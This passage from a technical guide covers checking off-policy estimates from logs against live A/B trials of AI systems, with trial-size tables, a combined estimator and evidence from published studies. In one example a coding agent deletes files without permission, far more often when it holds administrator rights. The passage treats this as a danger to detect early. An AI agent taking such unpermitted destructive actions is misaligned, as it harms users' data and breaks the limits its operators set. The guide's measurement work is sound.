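| Earliest disagreement | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs at turn 1 | Faulty random assignment, or different dates or users | Repair the comparison before going further |
| The candidate's actions after similar inputs | Scoring with different settings or without the candidate's memory, or a filter | Compare the full live inputs and settings with those used for scoring |
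| Inputs after one kind of action | Users react differently to the candidate's version of the action, or a hidden cause influenced the logged action | Add the third group described below |
| Inputs after many kinds of action, with a mean weight well below 1 | Missing histories or extreme weights | Estimate over fewer turns or rely on the trial |
| Outcomes only | A hidden cause that leaves no trace in the measured inputs, or outcomes that are missing or measured differently | Check how both systems record outcomes, then add the third group |

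If the outcomes agree but the inputs don't, either two errors have cancelled or those inputs have little effect on the outcome. Cancellation is dangerous because the errors may not cancel for the next candidate.

The third group lets the operator distinguish a hidden cause from a change in wording. The logging system still writes the replies, but the operator decides at random whether it refuses, using only recorded inputs. If users react to these refusals as they do in the log, the candidate's refusals must differ from the logged ones. If they react as they do to the candidate's refusals, a hidden cause probably influenced the logged ones. In the example with notes, 40% of refused users gave up in the log, but 30% would do so in the third group. The operator should use this group only for requests that are safe to answer and harmless to refuse.

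### How large the trial must be

The necessary size of the trial depends mostly on how rare the behaviour is. The table assumes the prediction from the log is exact. A doubling counts as detectable if the trial has an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level.

| Predicted rate | Sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once | Sessions to detect a doubling | Sessions to estimate it to within 20% |
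|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

A trial of 1,000 sessions with no incidents shows only that the incident rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000. The trial needs more sessions when the log's prediction is also uncertain. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 incidents in 10,000 sessions takes a trial of about 235,000 sessions if the weighted log has the same effective sample size.

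Comparing inputs can give a much earlier warning than comparing outcomes. In the coding example above, the second model deletes files without permission a hundred times as often when it has administrator rights. Suppose we predict from the weighted logs that an agent with the same deletion rates will have these rights in 1% of its sessions, but it obtains them in 1.5%. A trial needs about 3,500 sessions to detect this difference. Detecting the resulting rise in deletions, from about 10 to 12 in 10,000 sessions, would take about 136,000 sessions.

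This works only for dangers that depend on a known precursor. The trial can also still cause harm, since 100,000 sessions at a rate of 2 in 10,000 would produce about 20 incidents. The operator can start with a very small share of traffic, block the most harmful actions while recording the attempts, and expand the trial only if the inputs match the predictions.

Once the two sources agree, combining them can give a more precise result. In *Practical Improvements of A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2025) start from the fact that an ordinary trial of two identical systems still gives a noisy difference, whereas importance weighting would give exactly zero because every weight is 1. One of their estimators uses a trial that assigns half of the users to each system. Let w be the candidate's probability of a session's actions divided by the logging system's, and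 v the reverse. Each outcome in the logging group is multiplied by the smaller of w − 1 and 1. Each outcome in the candidate's group is multiplied by 1 − 2v if v is below ½ and by zero otherwise. The sum of the two groups' averages estimates the improvement.

The estimator therefore relies on the weights where the systems are similar and on the trial where they differ. It is unbiased if the propensities are correct. If a hidden cause distorts them, the estimator would bring the resulting bias into the trial, so the log and trial should be compared first.

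### How well logs have predicted live results

The evidence from live experiments is encouraging but narrow. The close match in the Microsoft spelling experiment came under the best conditions for weighting, where choices were randomised and their probabilities recorded.

*Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Shin and colleagues, 2026) deals with a more difficult case. In many advertising auctions the highest bid always wins, so every other ad has a propensity of zero. The researchers, most of whom work at the South Korean internet company NAVER, modelled how winning prices vary to estimate the probability that each bid would have won. They replaced the original propensities with these estimates and used them in a normalised weighted average.

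When compared with a two-week live test on a large commercial platform, the method's predictions of whether the click rate would rise or fall were correct 92% of the time, much more often than those of a simpler model of prices. This is good evidence that approximate propensities can help choose between ad policies. But the result doesn't measure how well the method predicts the size of the change, and if click rates rose in 92% of the comparisons, always predicting a rise would have done equally well. The method also treats variation in market prices as if the system had drawn it at random. If prices rise when users are keener to buy, that keenness is a hidden cause, and the logged covariates could balance despite it.

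OpenAI's replay tests, which used no weighting and included no user reactions, also usually predicted the direction correctly, but one forecast was far too low. An operator who needs to keep a harmful behaviour below a limit can't rely on the predicted direction alone.

Simulated users don't remove the need for live data. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used thousands of past experiments from the website Upworthy to test whether a language model's predictions could replace human outcomes. After calibration against human data, some methods recovered the true effect. But the conditions this depends on can't be verified for a new treatment, and they become less plausible the more the treatment differs from earlier ones.

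Sakhi and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo conclude that estimates from logs are still difficult to use in realistic settings and cannot replace live tests. The spelling and auction studies both concern single decisions with frequent outcomes such as clicks, so they do not show how well cumulative weights predict rare failures at the end of a long conversation.
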